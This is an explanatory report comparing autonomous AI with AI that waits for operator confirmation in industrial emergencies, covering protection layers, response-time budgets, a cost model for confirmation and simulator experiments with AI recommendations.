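# Autonomous AI and AI That Waits for Human Confirmation in Emergencies at High-Hazard Industrial Sites

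## How a plant responds to an emergency and where AI could act

Chemical plants, gas networks, power stations and oil and gas wells hold hazardous material at high pressure and temperature, or run heavy machinery at high speed. Automatic controllers make most routine corrections, and operators supervise them from a control room. In an emergency, the pressure, temperature or speed goes beyond what the equipment can withstand, and a person or a machine has to bring it back in time. Engineers are now testing two main designs of AI for this work. One acts by itself. The other recommends an action and waits for an operator to confirm it, which takes time but gives the operator a chance to catch a mistake.

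Plants already have several defences against such events, and some act without human confirmation. What an AI system could add depends on its place among them.

### One overpressure, layer by layer

A gas compression unit draws gas from a pipeline, compresses it and sends it on. Suppose a unit normally delivers gas at 60 bar, its piping has a maximum allowable pressure of 70 bar, and a valve downstream closes by mistake. The compressor keeps pushing gas into the blocked piping, and the pressure rises.

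Ordinary control responds at once. It compares the measured pressure with a setpoint, the value the operators have chosen, and corrects the difference. Here it slows the compressor and opens a recycle valve that returns gas to the inlet. Many disturbances end at this point without anyone in the control room acting.

But suppose the recycle valve sticks half open. At 64 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator becomes the next layer of protection. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what has happened and respond, perhaps by cutting the compressor's load or phoning the crew who can reopen the valve. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a 2013 conference paper, contrasts this layer with relief valves and safety systems because the alarm only notifies the operator, and the protection comes from a manual action that is open to human error.

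At 67 bar the unit trips. A trip is an automatic protective action that fixed logic triggers when a measurement crosses a limit. Here it stops the compressor and closes the valves that isolate it from the pipeline. This puts the unit in a safe state, in which the hazard cannot develop further. The sensors, logic and valves that carry out the trip form the safety instrumented system (SIS), which engineers keep separate from the ordinary control system.

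If the trip fails too, a relief valve opens mechanically near 70 bar and releases gas to a flare, which burns it, or to a vent. In the United States, the *Compressor stations* rules of the Code of Federal Regulations require relief or similar protection that keeps the pressure from exceeding the allowable maximum by more than 10 per cent, which makes the limit 77 bar in this example. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, lists more layers of protection, from the design of the process to the emergency response of the surrounding community (reproduced in a presentation by Honeywell, 2017).

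Rough arithmetic shows how much each layer contributes. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lets a designer claim at best one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one in 11 years. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. Engineers call this figure the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose that every control failure leads to an overpressure, that the operator performs at the typical level, and that the trip fails once in 100 demands. That trip sits on the boundary between the two lowest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs), the bands in which the standards grade reliability. The overpressure then reaches the relief valve about once in

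1 / (0.00001 × 8,760 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 11,400 years,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system and of each other, including their power supplies and wiring routes. An AI system that reads the same pressure sensor as the ordinary controller is not independent of it, because a drifting sensor gives both the same wrong reading.

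How much risk reduction a company could claim for an AI system would also depend on which layer the system belongs to. HSL (2016), a set of slides from HSE's laboratory, counts operator actions as part of ordinary control, and notes that IEC 61511 allows this layer a risk reduction of less than a factor of ten. The same limit would presumably apply to an AI system that moves setpoints, however well it performed. A company can claim more for an alarm, but under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* the alarm and the operator then count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet the standards for one. That guidance covers only functions in which a person responds. An AI system that helps the operator could fit within it, but one that responded by itself would need a separate justification.

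### Why the dispute concerns the time before the trip

Automatic action without permission is not new. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) start from the principle that staff should be in charge of automation and able to stop it. But they accept that a machine may start actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, such as a scram, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

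The US gas rules require automatic shutdown for some compressor faults but not for others. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a device that automatically shuts down a compressor's engine or turbine before it exceeds its maximum safe speed. For a loss of cooling or lubrication, the same section accepts either a shutdown device or an alarm, so the company may choose to let a person decide whether to shut the compressor down.

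A trip can work without a person largely because it does not depend on a diagnosis. Stopping and isolating the compressor will stop the pressure rise in the compression unit, whatever caused it. Some trips are harder to get right because they have to start something, such as emergency cooling, and HSE warns that these depend heavily on power and other utilities. Engineers can still decide in advance what these trips will do.

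Before the trip, the right action depends on the cause. If a valve has closed downstream, the operator should recycle gas and reopen the valve. If the pressure sensor has failed, the pressure may not have risen, and cutting the flow would create a disturbance. A brief dip in customers' demand may pass without any action. Slowing the compressor too far against a high outlet pressure can also cause surge, a violent reversal of flow that damages the machine.

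So an AI system in this interval has to recognize disturbances that the plant would correct unaided, and leave them alone. Acting on one is an unnecessary intervention. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, built a set of 13 simulated chemical-plant disturbances to test for this, among other things. The correct response to five of them is to do nothing.

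Waiting for the trip also has drawbacks, because an emergency shutdown halts production and puts the equipment through a risky transition. A spurious trip does the same when there is no real danger. Someone therefore has to act between the alarm and the trip. The length of that interval depends on the process safety time, which is the time from the start of a fault to the hazardous event if nothing responds. According to Alhazmi, operators still handle most abnormal situations in continuous chemical plants once a disturbance goes beyond what the automatic controls assume.

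Operators often respond to emergencies in poor conditions. One closed valve can set off alarms for pressure, temperature, flow and vibration, and then more alarms in the units upstream. When alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and judge them, it is called an alarm flood. HSE advises plants to avoid floods even under severe conditions, for instance by suppressing a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement has sounded.

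The operator also needs situation awareness, which means understanding what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation can reduce this awareness. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to assess control rooms, gives the example of a leaking tank. As long as an automatic pump keeps the level steady, the operators may not know that anything is wrong. When the pump can no longer keep up, they have to find out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. An AI system that corrected the compressor's pressure for an hour without telling its operator could create the same problem. A related risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it or to miss problems the machine does not report.

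### Three kinds of automation

The term "AI" covers very different systems, but most of the automation in a plant today is fixed logic rather than AI. Engineers write down the rule, the same inputs always give the same output, and an assessor can read the rule and test it. Trips work this way, and so do ordinary controllers, which apply a set formula to the gap between measurement and setpoint. More elaborate fixed logic might use a table that links each pattern of alarms to a response, but it contains no response for a combination of faults that its designers did not foresee.

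A controller can instead learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually on a simulated plant, receives a score for each result and adjusts itself until its scores stop improving. The finished controller can turn measurements into control moves very quickly. But nobody wrote the rule it follows, so people cannot check it by reading it, and good scores in the simulator do not guarantee sensible behaviour in conditions the simulator left out. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues add, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, that the method scales poorly to very large systems such as power grids and railways.

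In the newest kind, the language-model supervisor, a large language model reads a written summary of the plant's state, gives a diagnosis and chooses from a list of permitted actions, while ordinary controllers keep running the valves. In the design Alhazmi tested, the model could change nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, run one of four approved procedures, order a controlled shutdown or do nothing, but it could not move a valve directly.

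A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits. For changes to setpoints and control loops, it also simulated the plant's next six hours with and without the action. The program rejected any action that would cause or hasten a trip, or use too much of the remaining pressure or temperature margin. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once. If the revision was also rejected, the system took no action.

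These supervisors are slow compared with ordinary control systems. Alhazmi's ordinary controllers acted every 36 seconds. The language model ran when a new alarm sounded or at a check every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between decisions, and each accepted action took effect after a simulated three-minute delay. That may be quick enough for a chemical process that drifts over hours, but a compressor working against a closed valve could easily trip before the model's action took effect.

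### Degrees of authority

Any of these three kinds of automation can have more or less authority, so the type of software does not determine how much an operator controls. The usual way to describe authority comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the compressor, an automated system might collect every measurement, diagnose a closed valve and recommend more recycling, but leave the operator to open the recycle valve. Earlier scales could not describe this mixture because they ran along a single line from manual to automatic.

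The two designs differ mainly in the last two stages. The table places them between plain advice and full autonomy, and lists for each the nearest of the five levels that the NRC uses for nuclear plants. The fifth level, manual operation, involves no automation.

| Design | Nearest NRC level | What the AI does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Shared operation | Recommends opening the recycle valve, which the operator then does by hand | The pressure keeps rising towards the trip |
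| Recommend-and-confirm | Operation by consent | Opens the valve once the operator approves | The pressure keeps rising towards the trip |
| Act-unless-vetoed | Operation by exception, in part | Announces that it will open the valve, then does so when a set time runs out | The valve opens |
| Autonomous response | Autonomous operation | Opens the valve at once | The valve is already open |

An AI can advise operators by presenting several options instead of a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used in a power-grid control room that gives operators the evidence for and against a range of options. This is meant to keep them from relying on the tool too much or too little.

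"Operation by exception" has two meanings. In the NRC's version, automation runs by itself until it meets something unexpected, and operators must approve critical decisions. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the term for a system that announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time. The two designs could do opposite things in an emergency, although the paper treats them as roughly equivalent. If pressure rose unexpectedly, the NRC's version might stop and call the operator, while the other would go ahead unless the operator rejected the action in time.

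Choi and Kim recommend less automation for emergency procedures than for normal ones, so that operators keep authority. One of their reasons is that small modular reactors can cool themselves for long periods without human action (72 hours in one design). This reason does not apply to a gas compressor, which has no such grace period.

Scales like these are useful for naming designs but much less useful for predicting how well people will work with those designs. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that human-factors models had little success in predicting performance. Experiments are needed to find out whether operators do better with recommend-and-confirm than with autonomous response.

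### What "human oversight" can mean

Engineers, companies and lawmakers all use the phrase "human oversight", which can refer to at least three arrangements. Suppose the AI system's plan for the compressor has four steps: open the recycle valve, slow the compressor, stop it, and close the isolation valves.

The operator might approve each step. This gives four chances to see how the plant has reacted and change course, but it also means waiting for approval four times.

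Or the operator might approve the whole sequence with one command. The NRC describes reactors that start up this way. The automation completes one sequence and stops, and the operator checks the result before authorising the next. Some computerised procedures normally run through a set of steps on one authorisation but let operators take back control of each step (O'Hara et al.). A single approval saves time, but it is based on what the operator knew when giving it, so it offers no protection if the pressure sensor turns out to be faulty after the second step.

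In the last arrangement, the operator approves nothing but supervises the system and can stop it. The operator can have little direct involvement. In the most automated form of train rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues describe, the system detects problems, decides and acts, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds. In an emergency, the power to stop the system helps only if the operator notices the action, judges it to be wrong and intervenes before it takes effect. An operator can close a recycle valve again within moments, but stopping the system will not restart a compressor that has already shut down.

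## How much time confirmation costs and when it matters

Waiting for human confirmation adds a delay to a response that already has several. Whether this delay does harm depends on how fast the hazard develops and how much of the available time the sensors, valves and plant take to respond.

### Where the time goes

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the time from the initiating failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* repeats the standard's note that this time is a property of the process only. Faster software or a better-trained operator may respond sooner, but neither can lengthen the time available.

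Five steps have to fit inside that time. An instrument detects the fault, a person or a program diagnoses the cause and decides what to do, the valves move to their new positions, and the plant responds, for example by cooling down after its feed stops. AI could speed up the diagnosis and perhaps the detection, but no software can make a valve close faster than its actuator can drive it. Dropping the confirmation step shortens only the decision.

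Valves are often the slowest equipment in a safety function. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, uses a rule of thumb that a valve takes one second per inch of diameter, so a 30-inch valve might need 30 seconds. His firm normally specifies that a whole safety function must act within ten seconds, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Equipment also slows with age as valves stick and sensors foul, so Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) treats the spare time in a design as an allowance for this.

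Much of the process safety time can pass before any instrument shows a problem. In Marszal's example, a reactor's cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps moving for a while, then heat builds up, and then the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor has to warm through, so minutes may pass before the reading reaches the trip point. The committee has therefore been working on a second term, "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the reading reaches that point. Other engineers keep the old term but start it at the alarm or the trip, so two figures for process safety time may not be comparable.

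An AI system that recognized the pump failure from the pump's motor current could recommend an action long before the temperature alarm, giving the operator time to check the recommendation.

### Two illustrative cases

The figures in both of these examples are invented, but they are of a realistic size.

In the first, a steam turbine is driving a generator at full output when the connection to the grid opens. The steam keeps pushing, but there is no longer any electrical load to hold the shaft back, so it accelerates:

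2H · dω/dt = P

Here ω is the speed as a fraction of normal speed, t is time in seconds, and P is the surplus power as a fraction of the machine's rated power. The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning shaft could supply the rated power. With H = 5 seconds and P = 1, ω rises by 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 per second. After about one second, a turbine that normally turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute has reached 3,300, which is 10 per cent too fast.

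Nobody can read, judge and approve a recommendation in one second. Losing only a fifth of the load would extend the time to five seconds, which is still too short. Plants rely on governors and fixed overspeed trips instead. An AI system that had to wait for confirmation could help only beforehand, for example by advising the operator to reduce output because the grid connection looked unreliable.

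In the second example, gas flows into a closed vessel faster than it leaves. For an ideal gas at constant temperature, the pressure rises at

dP/dt = (R_s · T / V) × net inflow

where R_s is the gas constant for this particular gas (467 J/(kg·K), about right for natural gas), T is 300 kelvin, V is 50 cubic metres and the net inflow is 2 kilograms a second. That gives 467 × 300 / 50 × 2 ≈ 5,600 pascals a second, or 0.056 bar. If the alarm sounds at 60 bar and the trip acts at 67, the 7 bar between them last about 125 seconds. Allow three seconds for the sensor and alarm and 12 for a 12-inch valve to close, and about 110 seconds remain.

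Now suppose the response involves six valves, and the one that stops the inflow has to move last because the other five must first give the upstream gas somewhere else to go. If the operator approves each valve separately, at 20 seconds apiece, the approvals take 120 seconds and the vessel trips. Approving the whole sequence once takes 30 seconds and leaves 80 seconds to spare.

The sequence may take most of those 80 seconds. If each valve has to finish moving before the next one starts, six valves take 72 seconds. Detection, one approval and the valve movements then take 105 seconds in total, 20 seconds under the limit. Without the approval, the response takes 75 seconds.

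Autonomy therefore changes the outcome only if the time available is between 75 and 105 seconds, because both designs fail with less time and succeed with more. The vessel's 125 seconds could quite easily fall into that range. Incoming gas heats the contents as it compresses them, which can raise the pressure up to about 30 per cent faster than the simple formula predicts. At that rate, the 125 seconds would shrink to about 96, and the sequence would finish in time only if nobody had to approve it.

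Earlier detection could offset the approval delay. At the original rate, pressure rises 1 bar about every 18 seconds, so an AI system that made its recommendation 2 bar below the alarm point would gain about 36 seconds, more than the single approval takes. Even at the faster rate, it would gain about 27 seconds, enough for the approved sequence to finish before the trip.

### Why the valves have an order

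If the inlet valve could safely close first, the pressure would stop rising about 35 seconds after the alarm point, even with a 20-second approval. The operator could then approve the other five valves without hurrying. So the delay that confirmation adds depends partly on which valve has to move first.

The operator usually isolates the vessel before depressurising it, closing the valves that feed it and then opening a valve to the flare. If the operator opens the flare valve first, gas keeps entering the vessel while it vents, so the pressure falls more slowly, or not at all, and the flare burns gas that could have stayed in the pipeline.

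Isolation creates problems of its own. Liquid trapped between two closed valves expands as it warms and can burst the pipe, so every trapped section needs a route to a relief valve or vent. Closing the vessel's inlet while an upstream compressor is running can drive the compressor into surge, so its recycle valve has to open first or the compressor has to stop.

The flare also has limited capacity, which other units share. At 67 bar the example vessel holds about 2.4 tonnes of gas. Emptying it in 15 minutes sends an average of 2.7 kilograms a second to the flare, and emptying four such vessels together would send nearly 11. If the flare can take only 6, the vessels have to be emptied two at a time. An AI system that has data on only one vessel could propose emptying it when doing so would overload the flare.

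A valve may also fail to move. In BIC Magazine, Angela Summers, a specialist in safety instrumented systems, describes an inlet valve that fails open and does not respond when the operator follows the procedure and tries to close it. The operator then has to decide quickly whether to send someone to look, isolate further upstream or do something else. A sequence that runs on one approval needs to check each valve's position before continuing, and to stop if a valve has stuck. The new plan may then need a second approval, and the 20 spare seconds in the example would not be enough time to get it. An autonomous system would avoid that wait, but only if its designers had given it a safe alternative.

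### How much time designers allow an operator

An approval time of 20 or 30 seconds is very short by the standards of existing safety guidance. Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, as in the compressor example. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out when an operator may count as one of those layers. The operator must detect the problem, decide what to do and respond before the accident becomes unavoidable. They want the time available for all three to exceed five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and ten if someone has to go out into the plant. For the decision alone, they allow five minutes in a simple process and ten in a complex one.

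An analyst may assume an operator failure probability of 0.1, the same as HSE's typical figure, without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can respond without involving several people, and can see whether the action worked. In this method, cutting the available time to about two-thirds of the normal amount multiplies the error rate by ten. Bridges and colleagues also report 98 drills at three companies in which every operator finished in time. However, the fastest group averaged 2.2 minutes, which is longer than the gas vessel allows. Testers also handed operators a card instead of sounding the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it.

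Their method gives an operator no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. This is awkward for recommend-and-confirm because a system that reasons about causes would add the most to fixed logic when a fault is novel, but that is also when the person approving its advice has the least to check it against.

Alarm guidance is even more cautious. According to *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016), the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from an association of engineering companies, recommended a minimum response time of 20 to 30 minutes for alarms that count as a safety layer. The paper also describes how engineers justify each alarm and record its cause, consequence, operator action and response time, a practice that the guide and the American standard ISA-18.2 support.

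Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. They estimated the time from alarm to design limit by dividing the gap between them by the rate of change, as in the gas example, and checked the result with a dynamic simulation. They tried three faults: a loss of refrigerant that overheated a compressor's outlet, a blocked vapour line that raised the column's pressure, and a loss of feed that drained the column's base. All three developed in much less time than the 20-to-30-minute minimum, so the alarms could not count as protection.

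Nuclear regulators go furthest in expecting safety systems to act without waiting for people. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says automatic systems should handle the faults a plant is designed for without human help for about 30 minutes after the operator receives the signal that a safety system is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

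ONR bases the figure on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what has happened. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. An operator asked to confirm an action in the first minute after an alarm has to make a judgement when mistakes are most likely. The guidance allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, can respond sooner because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop.

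Under the same guidance, operators may start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is working correctly. An AI system could handle shutdowns the same way, letting the operator order one before the AI does but not block one that the plant's condition requires.

In American practice, the time allowed for manual actions depends on the number of individual actions. The criteria are in ANSI/ANS-58.8, now titled *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (American Nuclear Society, 2024). An earlier edition divided the time into indication, diagnosis and manipulation, with at least one minute for each separate manipulation, according to an industry white paper with comments from NRC staff (NRC, 2008). The white paper proposed that opening two valves and starting a pump should count as one manipulation if all the controls were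 on one screen. It also proposed allowing about a minute for diagnosis where distinct alarms led straight to a procedure. NRC staff objected that a cascade of alarms would slow people down.

By that count, six valves on separate screens would take six minutes. Grouped on one screen, they would take one minute. Another minute for diagnosis brings the total to 120 seconds, which is still slightly too long for the gas vessel.

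A case at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows how little spare time such estimates can leave. After an accident, operators would have to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water supply, which would take more than ten manual actions. The company changed its procedure in 1996 and assumed that 11.3 minutes would be available. At a minute per action, the switch would use almost all of that time. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the company lacked adequate evidence that operators could manage the switch in the worst case, in which one valve failed to close by itself. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis had left out plausible operator errors.

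Estimates of how often operators fail also differ widely. In its 1982 assessment *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful first phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later on. It assumed one failure in 10,000 for automatic safety controls. The operator failure rate for the first phase is a tenth of the 0.1 used in layer-of-protection analysis, and the agency called its own uncertainties very large. The figure for automatic controls describes fixed logic, so it cannot simply be applied to a learned controller or a language model.

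All these planning times are for operators who work out the response themselves. An operator confirming an AI's recommendation starts with a diagnosis on the screen. That should save time, and experiments can measure how much. But an operator who approves within 30 seconds has probably not repeated the diagnosis. Bridges and colleagues cite older nuclear data in which control-room staff had a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis after ten minutes and 99 per cent after 40. An operator deciding in 30 seconds may reject an absurd recommendation but approve a plausible one based on a faulty sensor.

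### When confirmation is worth the wait

Comparing the average loss under each design combines these considerations. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, weighing each one's misses and false alarms by the losses they cause and by how often failures occur. The comparison here is between an AI acting alone and the same AI waiting for approval.

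Suppose the AI proposes an action. With probability p the action is wrong, and carrying it out costs L_wrong. An autonomous system carries out every proposal, so its average loss is

p · L_wrong.

With confirmation, the operator catches a share q of the wrong actions, so only p(1 − q) · L_wrong remains. But confirmation also loses some correct actions. Let d be the chance that the delay defeats a correct response, s the chance that the operator refuses one, and L_missed the cost when a correct action does not happen in time. The average loss is then

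p(1 − q) · L_wrong + (1 − p)(d + s) · L_missed.

Confirmation is the better design when its total is smaller, which simplifies to

p · q · L_wrong > (1 − p)(d + s) · L_missed.

The left side is the loss that confirmation prevents, and the right side is the loss that it causes. For example, an AI might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the operator might catch 60 per cent of its errors. Delay might cause 2 per cent of the AI's correct responses to fail, and the operator might refuse another 3 per cent. With these figures, confirmation reduces the expected loss if a wrong action does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as failing to take a correct one.

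The table applies these figures to two actions. One is a shutdown that costs $100,000 if it was unnecessary and prevents $10 million of damage if it was needed. The other cuts off the gas supply to a town. Cutting it off by mistake costs $20 million, because engineers have to visit every property before they can restore the supply. Failing to cut it off when needed costs $5 million. The last three rows each change one thing about the second action.

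| Case | Loss prevented by confirming | Loss caused by confirming | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap shutdown | $3,000 | $475,000 | Autonomous response |
| Cutting off the town's gas | $600,000 | $237,500 | Recommend-and-confirm |
| The same, but delay defeats half of correct responses | $600,000 | $2,517,500 | Autonomous response |
| The same, but the AI is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time | $60,000 | $248,750 | Autonomous response |
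| The same, but the operator approves almost everything (q = 0.1, s = 0.005) | $100,000 | $118,750 | Autonomous response, narrowly |

For the cheap shutdown, autonomy is better with any realistic operator, because even one who caught every error would prevent only $5,000 of loss on average. For the gas cut-off, confirmation is worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls to about 2 per cent. The last row shows the risk of treating approval as a formality, since the operator still causes some delay but catches too few errors to make up for it.

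A missed action before the trip point usually leads to a trip, so L_missed should include the cost of a shutdown and the risk that the trip fails. If a shutdown costs $500,000, an accident costs $100 million and the trip fails once in 100 demands, then L_missed is about $1.5 million. With the original error rates, confirmation would be worthwhile for any action that costs more than about $2.4 million when it is wrong. A reliable trip therefore strengthens the case for waiting, because a late answer costs much less. It does not help if the AI's own action could disable the trip or create a hazard that the trip does not cover.

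The rule treats q and d as separate numbers, although both depend on how long the operator has. Giving the operator more time is worthwhile as long as the additional errors caught outweigh the additional responses lost. In the gas vessel, where the valves move one after another, approval can take up to 50 seconds without harm, but after that the valves cannot finish before the trip. A designer who knew the pressure rate well could give the operator 40 seconds instead of 30, but would still want a margin for uncertainty in the rate.

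Act-unless-vetoed deals with a different cause of delay, an operator who is too busy to answer. Suppose this is why half the correct responses in the table's third row come too late. A timer that starts the action after 40 seconds would remove that loss. Busy operators would catch fewer errors, say 40 per cent of them. The design would then prevent $400,000 of loss on average and cause $142,500, a better net result than either of the other designs.

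The calculation leaves out several things. It covers only cases where the AI proposes an action, so it ignores emergencies the AI fails to notice. It lets the operator answer only yes or no, though a good operator might think of a third action that is better than either. It assumes that the operator is equally likely to catch every error, but a drifting pressure sensor can mislead both the AI and the person checking it, so q can be lowest when it matters most. It also treats each decision separately, ignoring how frequent requests affect an operator's workload and how operators who rarely have to act lose skill.

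An average can also hide a very rare but catastrophic mistake, particularly when nobody knows its probability. The 1984 edition of the nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which NRC quotes, sets a limit that does not depend on averages. It allows operators to perform safety-related actions only where one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. A similar limit for AI would rule out autonomous control of any valve or pump where one wrong movement could cause a major accident, even if the average looked favourable.

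## Experiments in which operators received AI recommendations

Experiments on simulated plants can measure how much time an AI's diagnosis saves operators and how well the operators still understand what is happening.

Early systems followed fixed rules. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested one that helped nuclear operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event by using a database of symptoms and filtering out irrelevant alarms. They tested it on 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system cut both decision time and errors by 25 per cent. This gain is useful but limited, because layer-of-protection analysts allow five minutes for a decision in a simple process, and a quarter less would still be almost four minutes.

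In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues point out that Hsieh's team did not measure situation awareness, and that fixed rules are hard to apply when the situation is uncertain. They built a system that uses probabilities instead. Researchers in Turin and Dublin then tested it in a larger experiment, which they described in several papers.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

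The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by partly oxidising methanol with air. It has 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms unrelated to the fault. Participants worked at three screens, one of which listed the alarms and, for some groups, also showed procedures and AI suggestions.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 participants, whose average age was 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and a few doctoral students and professors also took part. Each watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes.

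The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. Group 1 had paper procedures and a list of alarms that all looked alike. Group 2 also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. Group 3 had the coloured alarms and could read the procedures on screen. Group 4 had the same support as group 3 plus the AI recommendations, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

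Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol storage tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing into the tank while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls and the tank could implode. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.

In the second scenario the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

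In the third scenario, a cooling fault in the heat-recovery section sets off an alarm flood. The operator cannot repair the fault from the control room, so he or she has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant, and then keep adjusting the reactor's cooling to stop the reactor from overheating. The target was to hold out for 18 minutes, by which time the researchers assumed the repair would be complete.

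### How the recommender chose its advice

The recommender's main part is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that also contains the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it from expert knowledge, mainly the physical equations of the process. For example, the tank's pressure depends on the mass of nitrogen and the volume it fills. The diagram divides each quantity into ranges and stores the probability of each range given the values of the others.

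It detects faults by looking for readings that do not fit together. For readings e₁, e₂ and so on, it calculates

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

The result is positive when the readings are less likely to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. In the first scenario, the nitrogen control is in automatic mode, which is normal, but the flow is lower than automatic mode should keep it. The program then tries possible faults and reports a failed control valve, because assuming that fault makes the readings consistent.

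Next it compares the available actions. The expected value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

where U(a, h) is the value of taking that action if the outcome is h, and P(h | e) is the probability of that outcome given the readings. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give a tank explosion a cost of about $1 million. The program looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and recommends the actions with the highest expected value.

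The diagram gives ranges, so its advice can be vague. For the first fault, it recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then picks an exact figure, in this case 5.6. If the controller's figure falls outside the recommended range, the operator sees only the range, so the advice stays within the diagram's limits.

In the second scenario, the program first diagnoses a fault in the control valve. When it checks again ten seconds later and the flow is still too low, it changes the diagnosis to a fault in the main nitrogen supply. A version that acted without waiting would have started by responding to the wrong fault.

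The AI showed participants the likely fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. Participants clicked a button to accept the advice and then made the changes themselves. The AI therefore only advised, whereas a recommend-and-confirm system would make the changes itself once the operator accepted.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues could not feasibly model the whole process for the third scenario, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. The recommender was therefore designed for every fault in the experiment, an advantage it would not always have in a real plant.

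### Large time savings on the simpler faults

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides the main comparison of the four groups, using data from 87 participants, including 21 each from groups 3 and 4. The table combines p-values from that paper with average times from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, whose two groups appear to be groups 3 and 4. All times start when the fault begins. The first control action is the switch from automatic to manual. The fourth column shows each difference divided by the typical spread within a group, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

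| Scenario and measure | Group 3, no AI | Group 4, with AI | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: first control action | 276 s | 107 s | 1.7 | below 0.001 |
| 1: final setting of the nitrogen valve | 339 s | 259 s | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 2: first control action | 267 s | 63 s | 2.5 | below 0.001 |
| 2: switch to the backup supply | 361 s | 155 s | 1.5 | below 0.001 |
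| 3: first control action | 190 s | 117 s | 0.8 | 0.153 |
| 3: survival time (longer is better) | 788 s | 680 s | 0.5 | 0.060 |

In the first two scenarios, people with AI advice took their first control action about three minutes sooner. The comparison between groups 3 and 4 involved 34 statistical tests, so one or two would probably have p-values below 0.05 even if the AI had no effect. But the p-values for the first control action are far below 0.05, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

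Some participants benefited more than others. In the first scenario, the AI group's times had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, which is more than their average, so most people probably acted quickly while a few took several minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away, and that many preferred the on-screen procedures.

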